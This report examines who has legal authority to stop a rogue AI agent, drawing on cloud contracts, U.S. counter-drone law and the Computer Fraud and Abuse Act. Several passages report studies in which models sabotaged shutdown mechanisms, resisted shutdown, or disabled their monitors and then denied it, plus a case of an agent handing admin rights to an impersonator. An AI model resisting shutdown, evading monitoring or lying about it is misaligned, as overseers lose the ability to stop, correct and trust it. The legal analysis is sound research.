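# Who Has Legal Authority to Stop a Rogue Autonomous System

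## What it means to have authority to stop a machine

Authority to stop a machine is the legal right to interrupt it, usually against the wishes or without the knowledge of whoever runs it. The ability to stop it depends on switches, passwords and network access. With a lathe or an escalator, the difference rarely matters, because the person beside the machine can reach the switch and nobody is likely to object. It matters more with AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to plan a task and carry it out through software tools. An agent's parts may run on computers belonging to two or three companies while it causes damage on the computers of a fourth.

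Suppose an agent running on a rented cloud server has got into a hospital's network and is overwriting drug orders and deleting appointments. The hospital's security team traces the traffic to the server and identifies the small firm that started the agent, but nobody there answers the phone. Three parties could now stop the agent. The hospital's team could use a weakness it has found in the server to log in and kill the program. The cloud company could suspend the account. The police could enter the data center and remove the machine.

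The hospital, the police and the cloud company have very different rights. The hospital may do almost anything to its own systems, such as unplugging them, cancelling passwords or blocking the rented server's address. Its rights end at the edge of its own network, and breaking into the rented server is on its face a crime, whatever the motive. The police can obtain a power to enter and seize, but they normally need a warrant from a judge first. The cloud company is in the best position, because its customers have agreed in advance to let it suspend their service. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, reserves the right in its standard customer agreement to suspend service immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that a customer's use poses a security risk to any third party. The hospital would count as a third party, but the clause doesn't require AWS to act, and the hospital never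 signed the agreement and has no say in the decision.

The party that sees the harm first has the weakest right to stop it. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) calls this mismatch the central legal problem with AI agents: whoever holds the authority may lack the technical means, whoever recognizes the danger may have neither authority nor means, and whoever profits from the agent may have no reason to step in. He coded recorded AI incidents and found no right to stop the system for most kinds of harm, and no means of stopping it for most physical and agentic ones.

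### Developer, operator, host

Disputes over an agent involve three roles. The developer is the company that built the AI model. The operator is the person or company that set the agent running and is responsible for its task. The host owns the computers on which the agent runs. One company can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI did in July 2026, when agents it was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff shut the agents out before anyone knew whose they were.

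The roles matter because each comes with a different way to stop the system. As Perez explains, a model asked to send an email only produces a request. An ordinary program that holds the account's password sends the email, and revoking the password, closing the account or cutting the connection will stop that program. The program and the model often run on servers belonging to different firms. If the host shuts down the program's server, the model still answers its other users, and the operator (or the agent, if it has the access) can restart the program elsewhere. If the developer stops the model from answering, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. The developer can stop the model only while it runs on the developer's own servers, because anyone who holds a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it without asking the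 developer.

In this report, a rogue agent is one that takes actions neither its developer nor its operator intended or permitted. The definition doesn't require malice. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm advising companies on the subject, describes an agent that pursues a legitimate goal by methods beyond its authorized scope. An agent can also go rogue because it malfunctions, for instance by deleting the wrong file because it has the wrong path, or because an outsider misuses it. Perez recounts a documented case in which an agent deleted its own files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's.

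An agent can also follow its own course and work around attempts to stop it. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues that Perez reviews, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task. The set-ups were contrived, and Perez takes the results to show that such behavior is possible, not that it is common. In a benchmark built from harmless, realistic scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16 percent of the time, one of the lowest rates among the kinds of misbehavior measured. More often, the agent drifted, taking one sensible-looking step after another until it had done something it should not have.

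If an operator deliberately uses an agent to attack a hospital, the agent isn't rogue in this sense. But the hospital can't tell the difference, because a malfunction, a hijacking and a deliberate attack may leave the same traces in its logs. A rule that let the hospital act against only one of the three would therefore be of little use during the incident. The cause will matter later, when people argue over who pays or who goes to prison.

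### Why interference starts out unlawful

The law starts by protecting the system's owner. Under Article 2 of the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, every member country must make it a crime to enter any part of a computer system intentionally and "without right". The United States signed the treaty on November 23, 2001 (*Senate Treaty Document 108-11*, 2003) and later ratified it. Liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute against computer intrusion, also depends on whether the person had authorization.

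Besides entry, the hospital's team would risk two more offenses. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) compares deleting data to destroying a physical object, so wiping the agent's files would be a second offense. Seriously hindering a computer from working properly, which is the team's aim, would be a third.

Shutting down someone else's machine can also be a wrong under private law. Trespass to chattels, the civil wrong of interfering with someone's movable property, covers computers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), which Perez discusses, the California Supreme Court refused to apply it to electronic messages that neither damaged the receiving system nor impaired its functioning. That exception doesn't protect someone who forces a shutdown, because a shutdown is meant to impair the system's functioning.

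Whether stopping a machine is legal then depends on the words "without right". The Council of Europe's explanatory report defines them as acting without authority, whether legislative, executive, administrative, judicial, contractual or consensual, and without any established legal defense. The report does not bind any country's courts, and each country fills in the details itself. Authority to stop a machine can come from five sources.

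- **Ownership.** Owners may stop their own machines and may let others do it for them. On a rented server ownership splits, because the host owns the hardware while the software and data belong to the customer.
- **Contract.** The operator can agree beforehand that someone else may cut it off, as AWS's customers do. AWS may also terminate an account to comply with "requests of governmental entities", so a police officer without a warrant can at least ask.
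- **Statute.** A legislature can give the power to an official, or to everybody. London's railway byelaws forbid stopping an escalator except in an emergency, which leaves any passenger free to stop one when there is an emergency.
- **Court order.** A judge can command someone to stop a system, or authorize someone else to go in and stop it.
- **Emergency declaration.** Some powers stay locked until an official declares or finds an emergency. The finding opens the power without the hearing that a court would hold first.

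The explanatory report also lists self-defense and necessity among the defenses, and the hospital's lawyers would certainly consider them. These defenses give much less assurance than the five sources above. People with a warrant or a contract know their legal position before they act, while someone who breaks into a server and pleads necessity learns only afterwards, from a prosecutor or a judge, whether the plea holds.

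### Ordering a halt and carrying one out

To interdict a system is to stop, seize or disable it without the consent of whoever runs it. One way is a halt order, a legal command to a person or company to stop a system it controls. The other is direct action, which means disabling the system oneself. Lawyers call direct action self-help when a private party takes it without a court order or official permission, as in the hospital's plan to log in to the server.

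Public debate about AI "kill switches" is mostly about halt orders. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) applies the term to a June 12, 2026 letter in which the U.S. Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. A bill introduced in Congress that July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the government would still rely on the company's cooperation.

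The weak point of any halt order is that it relies on someone who can be found, who controls the system and who will obey. In the hospital's case, an order to the operator would go to an inbox nobody reads, while an order to the host would probably work within minutes. Direct action needs nobody's cooperation, but whoever goes into the server has to know that it is the right one and what else is running on it. The host knows this far better than the hospital or the police do, which is a good practical reason to send the host an order rather than go into the server directly.

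People also confuse two kinds of legal rule when they discuss kill switches. One requires a company to build a system that people can stop, while the other empowers somebody to make the company stop it. The European Union's AI Act has a clear example of the first kind, which requires high-risk systems to let the human overseer interrupt them through a "stop" button or something similar. Perez observes that no public authority has power over that button.

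The June letter had the opposite problem. The government issued an order that the company had no means of carrying out precisely. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. If the law had required Anthropic to build a more selective shutoff beforehand, the same order would have cut off far fewer people.

### Five questions to ask of any power to stop

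Powers to stop things turn up all over the law, in workplace safety, pollution control, contract and criminal procedure, and they are hard to compare by name. It helps to put the same questions to each:

1. Who may act?
2. What may they do?
3. What must they know first?
4. How fast can they act?
5. Who reviews the act, and who pays for mistakes?

The answer to the first can be anyone, as with the escalator, or a single trained person. Refineries fall between the two. Perez writes that under the rule California adopted after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, any employee may recommend, but not order, a shutdown because of a safety hazard. The qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

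Refineries also show why the second question matters, because cutting the power to a running chemical process can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. When a federal court halts work at a dangerous workplace, its order must let the people needed to shut down the operation "in a safe and orderly manner" remain. The problem is milder for agents. Stopping an agent doesn't undo the messages it has sent or the payments it has made, and cutting the power may destroy logs that investigators will want. The authority to stop a system also does not necessarily include the authority to inspect it. AWS may suspend a customer, but it promises not to access the customer's content except to run the service or to comply with the law or a binding government order.

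The third question is what a person must know, and the standards range from suspicion to proof. AWS needs only to "reasonably determine" that there is a risk. Under a rule the Supreme Court upheld in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), a worker may refuse a task that he reasonably believes would kill or seriously injure him, but he cannot close the plant on that belief. With agents, the evidence may be unreliable. Perez cites experiments in which models disabled the mechanisms monitoring them and then denied it.

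How quickly an authority can stop a machine depends largely on whether a judge must approve the stop beforehand or can review it afterward. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot shut the site. The inspector can only warn the employer and the workers, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, when a lawsuit is impracticable. Either process may be too slow for software, since an agent that can empty a database in a few minutes will finish before anyone has drafted a petition. Kolt (2026) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that operate at unprecedented speed and scale.

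Discussions of kill switches give the last question the least attention, though it probably has the most influence on whether anyone uses one. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked the order, faulting the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department then issued a second order with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, according to Perez.

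A host faces far less risk. AWS's agreement excludes liability for loss of service, and a suspended customer still owes the fees billed during the suspension. A mistaken suspension therefore costs the host little but may ruin the customer. The contract gives the hospital no protection if the host decides to wait.

Perez divides the same issues into four parts: capacity (what it is possible to stop), authority (who may stop it), trigger (what evidence is enough) and standing (whose knowledge counts). He treats speed as part of capacity, and the right to contest a stop as part of authority. Standing makes the third of the five questions more precise. In the hospital, a nurse who notices wrong drug orders may know about the agent's damage an hour before anyone else, but neither the host's contract nor the law of warrants requires anyone to act on her word.

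## Drones: who may jam, seize or shoot one down

American law on stopping other people's machines is probably most detailed for drones. A drone can hover over a full stadium while its pilot stands a mile away, so the people below often have nobody they can order to land it. The alternative is to act on the drone itself. *Congress let more law enforcement agencies to down rogue drones* (Funk, 2026) describes systems that jam a drone's radio link or force it to land, microwaves and lasers that disable it, small drones that ram it, and guns. Almost anyone who used one of these against a drone in the United States without special authority would commit a federal crime.

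### Why disabling a drone is normally a crime

Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft. The aircraft-sabotage statute, 18 U.S.C. 32, dates from 1956 and carries up to 20 years in prison for willfully damaging, destroying or disabling an aircraft. Congress wrote it with airliners in mind, but it makes no exception for aircraft with nobody on board, so a homeowner who shoots down a drone over the garden risks being charged under it.

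Methods less forceful than shooting a drone down can violate other laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) lists the criminal laws each method may break, and the radio laws add three more prohibitions. The table's last column shows whether the main counter-drone statute, 6 U.S.C. 124n, lifts each prohibition for the agencies it names.

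| Law | What it forbids | Method it may catch | Lifted by 124n? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 32 | Damaging, destroying or disabling an aircraft | Bullets, lasers, ramming | Yes |
| 49 U.S.C. 46502 | Aircraft piracy: seizing an aircraft by force or threat | Taking over the controls | Yes |
| 18 U.S.C. 1030 (CFAA) | Entering a computer without authorization | Hacking the drone | Yes |
| 18 U.S.C. 1367 | Interfering with satellite communications | Jamming or faking satellite signals | Yes |
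| 18 U.S.C. chapter 119 (wiretap law) | Intercepting the content of communications | Reading the video or control link | Yes |
| 18 U.S.C. chapter 206 (pen-register law) | Recording signaling data without a court order | Identifying a drone from its signals | Yes |
| 47 U.S.C. 301 | Transmitting by radio without authorization | Any jammer | No |
| 47 U.S.C. 302a | Making, importing, selling or using equipment that breaks the interference rules | Buying or using a jammer | No |
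| 47 U.S.C. 333 | Willfully interfering with authorized radio communications | Jamming | No |

Under the two surveillance laws, even detecting a drone can be illegal. Watching it through a camera or listening for its motors is legal, but reading the signals between the drone and its pilot, often the quickest way to find the pilot, may count as a wiretap.

### Lifting named laws for named agencies

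Congress left all of these prohibitions in force but wrote exceptions for particular agencies. Each exception begins with "notwithstanding", lists the laws it overrides, and names the officials it authorizes to act. The Defense and Energy Departments received theirs in December 2016.

The Defense clause, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* (10 U.S.C. 130i), sets aside the six laws at the top of the table. The Secretary of Defense defines what counts as a threat, in consultation with the Secretary of Transportation. The Energy clause, *Protection of certain nuclear facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* (10 U.S.C. 6227, formerly 50 U.S.C. 2661), covers nuclear sites and allows the Secretary of Energy to act "notwithstanding any provision of title 18".

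Both ways of drafting leave gaps. A list protects officials only from the laws its drafters remembered to include. The Energy Department's formula covers every crime in title 18, including any that nobody thought of, but it doesn't cover aircraft piracy, which is in title 49.

An exception of this kind applies only to the officials it names. It also doesn't require them to act, because the text uses the word "may". A stadium owner can't require the FBI to take down a drone, just as the hospital couldn't require AWS to suspend a customer. Congress could write a similar exception for AI agents, and would face the same choice between a list and a broad formula.

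### Section 124n step by step

In October 2018 Congress gave a similar power to the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Section 124n has the same heading in the U.S. Code as the Defense Department's provision and sets aside the same six laws.

The original power protected only a "covered facility or asset". The Attorney General or the Secretary of Homeland Security had to identify the place as high-risk after an assessment, and it had to serve a listed mission, such as border security, Secret Service protection, federal courts, federal prisons or major events that DHS has rated for risk. State prisons and private power plants were not on the list. A governor could ask for federal help at a mass gathering, but the federal team could not delegate its power to the local police. Since a 2025 amendment, the Justice and Homeland Security departments may also act when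 necessary "to enforce the law" or "protect the public", which the Congressional Research Service reads as extending their power beyond covered facilities.

**The threat.** To defend a covered facility, officials need a "credible threat" to its safety or security. Section 124n does not define the phrase.

The agencies may track a drone, including by intercepting its control signals, and warn its operator. They may also disrupt or take over its controls, confiscate the drone, and use reasonable force to disable or destroy it. The section does not require a warrant, although police normally need a court order before they intercept a communication.

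The departments must coordinate with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) whenever an action "might affect aviation safety". The section doesn't specify how far in advance they must do so. It gives the FAA no express veto, but the FAA keeps its own power to close the airspace.

Officials acting against a drone may intercept its communications only as far as the action requires. They must delete records of those communications within 180 days unless an investigation, a lawsuit, a continuing security operation or another law requires keeping them longer.

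Congress originally set the federal power to jam, seize or shoot down drones to expire after four years. Between December 2022 and March 2025, it extended the deadline nine times, once by only five weeks. Under the current text, the federal power ends on September 30, 2031, and the newer state and local power ends on December 31, 2031, which probably explains why accounts of the expiry date differ.

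### What the SAFER SKIES Act gave the police

The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law on December 18, 2025 as part of the annual defense authorization act, added state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies to section 124n. Trained officers in these agencies may now take the same kinds of action as federal agents, and the Act sets aside conflicting state and local laws as well as the six federal ones.

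The local power is broader than the original federal one in one respect. It covers threats to people, facilities and assets in general, as well as to large public gatherings, critical infrastructure and prisons, and the federal government does not have to designate the place first.

Under conditions set by Congress, only officers certified through a single national school may disrupt, take over or destroy a drone, and they may use only technology on a list that six federal bodies maintain jointly. Within 48 hours of an interdiction, the agency must tell the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security when and where it acted, what the threat was, which equipment it used and what happened to the drone. Anyone with authority under section 124n who knowingly acts without the required federal coordination risks a fine of up to $100,000 per violation or suspension of that authority.

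The Act does not extend to stadium owners, airports, utilities or security firms. Private prison companies seem to be an exception, because the statute's definition of a correctional agency includes a private party that runs a prison under contract with a state or local law enforcement agency. The Act's implementing rule adopts that definition.

### The rule of July 2026

The Justice Department and DHS released that rule on July 1, 2026, and it took effect the same day. It is an interim final rule, so it became binding before the public had commented on it. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026), the departments justified skipping the usual comment period by citing the Act's 180-day deadline and urgent public safety needs. They accepted comments afterwards, until September 4.

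Section 124n does not define a credible threat, but the rule's text, beginning with the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* (2026), does. A threat is credible if a reasonable person with the officer's training, experience and knowledge at the time would conclude that the drone poses a risk that the officer can put into words. Relevant signs can include flying in restricted airspace, ignoring warnings, making evasive maneuvers or carrying an unusual attachment. Past incursions at the same place can support the finding, but the officer also needs a current sign that this drone is dangerous. The officer may not count activity that the First Amendment protects.

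Even when a threat is credible, officers must use the least disruptive method that will work, and should warn the pilot first if they have the time and equipment. They must not act if bringing the drone down would endanger the public more than the drone does.

Officers can be certified at two levels. The first requires an online course and lets an officer detect drones, warn their pilots and confiscate drones that are no longer flying. The second lets an officer stop drones in flight, which the rule calls mitigation. It requires a drone pilot's license and training at the FBI's school at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama. The Congressional Research Service says the standard course there lasts two weeks. Officers who will work only at prisons can take a shorter one.

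The officer who activates the counter-drone system must hold the second certificate, and supervision by a colleague who holds it is not enough. A commander of any rank may order that officer to hold back, but may not order an interdiction that the officer thinks unjustified. This applies even when the officer is the most junior person in the command post and the commander is the chief of police. The agency may not punish an officer who declines in good faith.

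The agency normally gives notice through a federal portal at least 30 days before an operation. At least seven days before, it files an operations plan signed by a senior official and certified by a lawyer. The Justice Department and DHS do not approve or reject these filings, so the agency doesn't have to wait for a reply. But if the plan conflicts with a federal operation, the Justice Department can make the agency change or postpone it. Fixed sites such as prisons can get a standing plan for up to a year, which is more useful against drones that arrive without warning.

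Once the equipment is in place, an officer can act within seconds. The agency must notify the FAA within five minutes of switching on an interdiction system, or as soon as it practically can. If a drone poses an imminent risk to human life and advance coordination is impracticable, a certified officer may act before coordinating, and the agency has two hours afterward to send the notices.

The federal government does most of the review, after the fact, and can audit agencies, suspend certificates and impose fines. An officer who breaks the rule isn't automatically exposed to prosecution for aircraft sabotage, because the Attorney General decides whether the officer acted outside the statute's protection. The rule doesn't provide compensation when police destroy a harmless drone, and it creates no right enforceable in court. The owner would have to rely on general law, such as a Fourth Amendment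 claim for an unreasonable seizure.

Once the drone is on the ground, the ordinary law of evidence and search warrants applies to whatever is in its memory.

### The radio laws Congress did not lift

The "No" entries in the table quickly caused problems, because jamming is one of the most common ways to stop a drone and section 124n does not lift any of the three radio laws that forbid it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates non-federal use of radio, tried to address this on July 2 with four decisions by its staff.

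The FCC's *Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* (2026) addresses the ban on unauthorized transmission by letting qualifying agencies transmit nationwide for 180 days, until about December 29, 2026. It waives 18 parts of the commission's rules as far as necessary, and FCC staff can withdraw the permission without a hearing. The order covers only equipment on a federal list of approved makes and models. The July 1 rule lets agencies use unlisted models of a given type of equipment until the list has entries for that type, but a police force using an unlisted jammer would still need separate permission from the FCC.

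A second decision lets manufacturers import listed jammers and market them to the police, and a third lets companies test jammers on their own equipment. The fourth concerns section 333, the ban on willful interference, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) describes as a long-standing obstacle to counter-drone work outside the federal government. The FCC staff concluded that section 333 does not bind the federal government. They reasoned that local police who follow the Act's requirements, under federal supervision, are also exempt through "derivative immunity".

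CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked the FCC on August 3 to reconsider all four decisions. It mainly objects that Congress listed the laws it wanted to lift and left out section 333, so the FCC cannot add it. CTIA also argues that derivative immunity belongs only to agents of the federal government, while the July 1 rule describes local police as acting under their own authority. The first objection looks hard to answer, because the exception rests entirely on Congress's list of laws. The FCC can reply that Congress gave it a part in approving the technology and is unlikely to have meant every approved jammer to stay illegal, though CTIA argues that jammers shouldn't be on the approved technology list at all.

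CTIA worries that jammers can disrupt phones and other lawful radio use nearby. It wants the police to warn or consult affected license holders before using one, and to have someone on call who can switch it off. It would prefer that the FCC start with a closely monitored pilot program. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the FCC invited responses to the petitions, with the last replies due on September 29.

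### A drone over a stadium

Suppose a small drone with a package taped underneath appears above the upper deck during a football game, and nobody knows who is flying it. The FAA bans drones around large stadiums during major games, so the flight is already illegal.

The stadium's owner can stop the game, move people under cover and call the police. The owner can also track the drone with cameras and microphones, which don't intercept its signals. A fixed net put up over the stands beforehand is lawful too, because the rule treats it as a barrier the pilot has to avoid. But the owner may not jam, hack or shoot the drone, even though it is above the owner's property and customers. Nor can the owner hire a specialist firm to do so, because the firm has no authority of its own, and the rule bars contractors from operating interdiction equipment even when they work for the police.

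A police officer without counter-drone training can do ordinary police work, such as searching the parking lots for the pilot, ordering the pilot to land and picking up the drone if it crashes. An officer with the online certificate can also use approved equipment to trace the drone's signals back to the pilot. Neither may interfere with the drone in flight, even under the emergency exception. Even catching a drone in the air by hand requires the higher certificate. An officer without that certificate who shot the drone down to save lives would have to plead necessity, as the hospital's team would after breaking into the server.

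An officer with the higher certificate may bring the drone down if the agency has completed its filings and the equipment is approved. The package and the restricted airspace are strong evidence of a credible threat, but the officer's team must still make reasonable efforts to check that the drone isn't a known, authorized aircraft, perhaps the broadcaster's. Shooting or jamming the drone could drop it and its package onto the crowd in the stands, so the better choice may be to take over its controls and steer it to an empty lot. If no available equipment can do that safely, the rule may require the officer to leave the drone in the air.

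The FBI faces the fewest restrictions. The July rule's 30-day notice doesn't apply to it, and it can act under the federal part of section 124n, either because DHS has rated the game as a special event or, since the 2025 amendment, to protect the public. It must coordinate with the FAA if the action might affect air safety. If an FBI team is working at the stadium, the local police must accept its tactical direction. Most games will have no FBI team, so the bureau's powers will do little to protect spectators at them.

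### El Paso, February 2026

Two incidents near El Paso, Texas, show how stopping a drone can go wrong even when trained federal staff do it. Late on February 10, 2026, the FAA announced a ten-day closure of the airspace over the city, but reopened it within hours. According to Funk's sources, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had used an anti-drone laser without coordinating with the FAA, which feared for the safety of nearby airliners.

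The government blamed a Mexican cartel's drone. A U.S. official told NPR that the Pentagon had let CBP use the laser and that the target now appeared to have been a mylar party balloon (Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Published accounts disagree on whether the laser hit anything. NPR's source said CBP shot the object down, and the trade publication DroneXL (2026) also reports a hit, on metallic balloons, but the Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) states that the shot missed. DroneXL counts 14 canceled flights.

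On February 26 the military used a laser to destroy a CBP drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles to the southeast. Officials told The New York Times that CBP had not told the Pentagon it was flying a drone, according to DroneXL. The agencies' joint statement, quoted by the Associated Press, called the target a "seemingly threatening unmanned aerial system" in military airspace. The FAA closed more airspace, this time without affecting commercial flights.

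Both mistakes came from failing to identify the object and to tell the people who needed to know. CBP and the military had legal authority to interdict drones and were already required to coordinate with the FAA. The July rule addresses such failures by local police, who must designate someone to keep track of known aircraft and must check before acting, but it doesn't cover federal operations.

Accountability has been slow. The $100,000 fine was in force by then, and its wording seems broad enough to cover CBP, but the Attorney General would have to sue another department to collect it. In a March 13 letter, Senator Duckworth's office (2026) asked three inspectors general to investigate coordination between the agencies. On April 10 the FAA (2026) announced that it and the Pentagon had assessed the laser and found no undue risk to passenger aircraft. That assessment addresses the danger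 to airliners but not the risk of hitting the wrong drone.

### How many people should have the power

Accidents like these are an argument for limiting the power to a few agencies. Every new agency could mistake a balloon or a friendly drone for an attacker, drop wreckage on a crowd or jam somebody's phone. Two federal bodies could not keep track of each other's aircraft along one stretch of border, and hundreds of police departments might do worse. Funk wrote after the first closure that the wider police power could make such situations more likely.

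Restricting this authority also caused problems. In December testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2024), the Justice Department called the 2018 power "crucial but inadequate". It asked Congress to extend federal protection to vulnerable sites such as airports and critical infrastructure, and to let state and local police act on their own. The 2026 soccer World Cup strained federal teams. ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026), citing the rule, reports that the authorities had recorded more than 600 drone incursions at American venues by June 20, with a month of the tournament left. That figure counts entries into restricted airspace regardless of intent, and some of the pilots may only have wanted pictures.

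Air safety is an argument both for and against using counter-drone technology. Dennis Tajer, a spokesman for the American Airlines pilots' union, told Funk that he worried more about a jet hitting a drone than about the technology, though he added that officials had released few details about the laser.

The evidence from El Paso supports strict coordination more than a short list of agencies, since both errors came from bodies that had held the power for years. For now, training restricts who can use the power more than the list does. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FBI's school had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by July 1, 2026. The country has about 18,000 police agencies. An accredited agency may lend its team to a neighbor under a written agreement, but most towns still have nobody nearby who may lawfully bring a drone down.

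Congress has left open whether private owners should also get counter-drone powers. The SAFER SKIES Act requires the Attorney General to report on whether local police can fully protect critical infrastructure and, if they can't, to recommend how to extend the powers to its owners. The July rule requires agencies to count the requests for protection they receive from infrastructure and airport owners, and the ones they can't meet. The first report is due by December 18, 2026.

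## The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the ban on hacking back

Congress has exempted trained police officers from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) when they take over a drone's controls. It has made no such exception for a hospital whose security team wants to log in to a rented server and shut down an agent that is overwriting the hospital's drug orders. Under the CFAA, logging in would probably be one crime and shutting down the agent another.

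### Getting into someone else's computer

The Act originally covered computers that held national-security or financial data or that the government used when it was passed in 1984. Since 1996 it has covered any "protected computer". The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines the term to include any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, including computers abroad whose use affects American commerce. In practice, that covers almost everything connected to the internet. The Act excludes automated typewriters and hand-held calculators, but it has no exception for a computer being used in an attack, so the rented server has the same protection as the hospital's own machines.

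Section 1030(a)(2) makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing such a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding one's authorized access. The Supreme Court interpreted these words in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was entitled to use for work. The Court reversed his conviction. As the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) summarizes the holding, people exceed their authorized access when they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, but not when they use permitted information for an improper purpose. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down.

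Van Buren's bad motive didn't matter because he was authorized to access the system. By the same logic, a good motive shouldn't help someone who enters without authorization. The hospital's team has no account on the rented server and would enter through a security flaw, so its access would clearly be unauthorized.

The team may still look at anything the server makes public. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that collecting publicly available data isn't access "without authorization."

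### Why deleting the agent counts as damage

The CFAA's three damage offenses, all in section 1030(a)(5), differ mainly in what a prosecutor must prove about the defendant's state of mind.

| Offense | Entry | Damage | Maximum for a first offense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1030(a)(5)(A) | None needed; knowingly sending a program, code or command is enough | Intentional and without authorization | 10 years |
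| 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentional and without authorization | Reckless | 5 years |
| 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentional and without authorization | Any damage, if it also causes loss | 1 year |

The five- and ten-year maximums apply only if the act had one of several listed consequences, such as losses of at least $5,000 within a year, a threat to public health, or damage to ten or more computers. Otherwise, the maximum is one year. Intentional damage that causes serious injury or death can bring much longer sentences.

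Under the Act, damage covers anything that harms the "integrity or availability" of programs, stored data or whole computer systems. The agent's software is a program, and killing it makes it unavailable. If the hospital's team sends the kill command, it commits the most serious of the three offenses, because it knowingly transmits a command and intends the damage.

A prosecutor has to prove only that the team meant to kill the program, even if the team says it did so to protect patients. In the same section, Congress required an intent to defraud for computer fraud and an intent to extort for computer extortion. The damage offenses have no similar purpose requirement, and no clause excuses a victim who is defending itself.

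The $5,000 threshold wouldn't protect the team for long either. The Act's definition of loss includes the cost of investigating and restoring the system and revenue lost during the interruption. Even a small firm's losses could reach that figure within days.

Prosecutors might well decline to charge the hospital. Since 2022, Justice Department policy has told them not to charge good-faith security research, but this covers people who test or fix flaws while trying to avoid harm, and the hospital's team would be deliberately shutting down a stranger's program. The department has also advised victims of intrusions not to enter or damage other systems, whatever their motive. Even if nobody prosecutes, the operator could sue under Section 1030(g), which lets anyone who suffers damage or loss bring a civil claim within two years if the case involves one of the more serious consequences, such as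 a $5,000 loss.

### The exception for police and intelligence agencies

Under section 1030(f), the CFAA does not prohibit "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by a law enforcement agency or a U.S. intelligence agency. This exception covers state and local police as well as the FBI.

The exception in section 1030(f) covers only "lawfully authorized" activity, so a detective who broke into the rented server on a hunch couldn't rely on it. The detective needs authority from another source, usually a warrant or the consent of someone entitled to give it. The exception then keeps the CFAA from criminalizing what that source allows, which is why the Congressional Research Service describes it as a disclaimer. The drone statute, 6 U.S.C. 124n, goes further by granting a power and lifting the laws that would forbid its use.

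The exception doesn't cover many public bodies, such as county hospitals and health departments, because they aren't law enforcement agencies. It is also unclear from the text whether the exception covers a private security firm working under police direction. The drone rule, by contrast, explicitly bars contractors from operating the equipment.

### What owners, victims and hosts may already do

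The hospital needs no exception to defend its own network, such as by blocking the rented server's traffic, because its team doesn't access anyone else's machines. Blocking the traffic may make the agent fail at its task, but it changes nothing on the rented server.

The team may also set traps inside its own network, such as fake patient records that waste an intruder's time. *Cyber Offense*, an article on how far private organizations may go, notes that people now call such measures "hacking back" too, although the term traditionally meant breaking into the attacker's systems. The broader usage obscures a legal distinction. A passive fake record on the hospital's server is lawful, but one that wipes the computer of anyone who opens it could be a damage offense.

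Congress set roughly the same limit in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law let companies run defensive measures on their own systems, and on other people's with written consent, but excluded measures that destroy or substantially harm a third party's system.

The host can stop the agent at its source, because the customer has agreed to let it. The terms vary among the large cloud companies. AWS's clause covers a security risk to any third party, but Google and Microsoft set different conditions:

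- **Google Cloud's** standard terms have normally given a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of the acceptable-use policy. Google can suspend at once for narrower reasons, including protecting its own services or its other customers.
- **Microsoft** forbids customers to use its online services to try to gain unauthorized access to any device, account or network. It can suspend a customer without notice if it believes an immediate suspension is required, but only to the extent reasonably necessary.

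Amazon's wording is best for the hospital because it expressly protects outsiders. The hospital would be in a stronger position under Google's terms if it were a Google customer. Microsoft's limit matters more to the operator, which may run its payroll from the same account as the agent.

None of these clauses requires the host to act. They also don't cover an agent that has moved to a hacked home computer or to the operator's own hardware, where there may be no cloud contract.

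### Necessity and trespass

The hospital's best argument for going further comes from cases about boats in storms. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), a family caught in a storm on Lake Champlain tied their sloop to a private dock. The dock owner's employee untied it, and the storm drove it ashore. The Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity had entitled the family to use the dock. Two years later, in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation*, a ship stayed tied to a Minnesota dock during a storm and battered it. The court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay for the damage.

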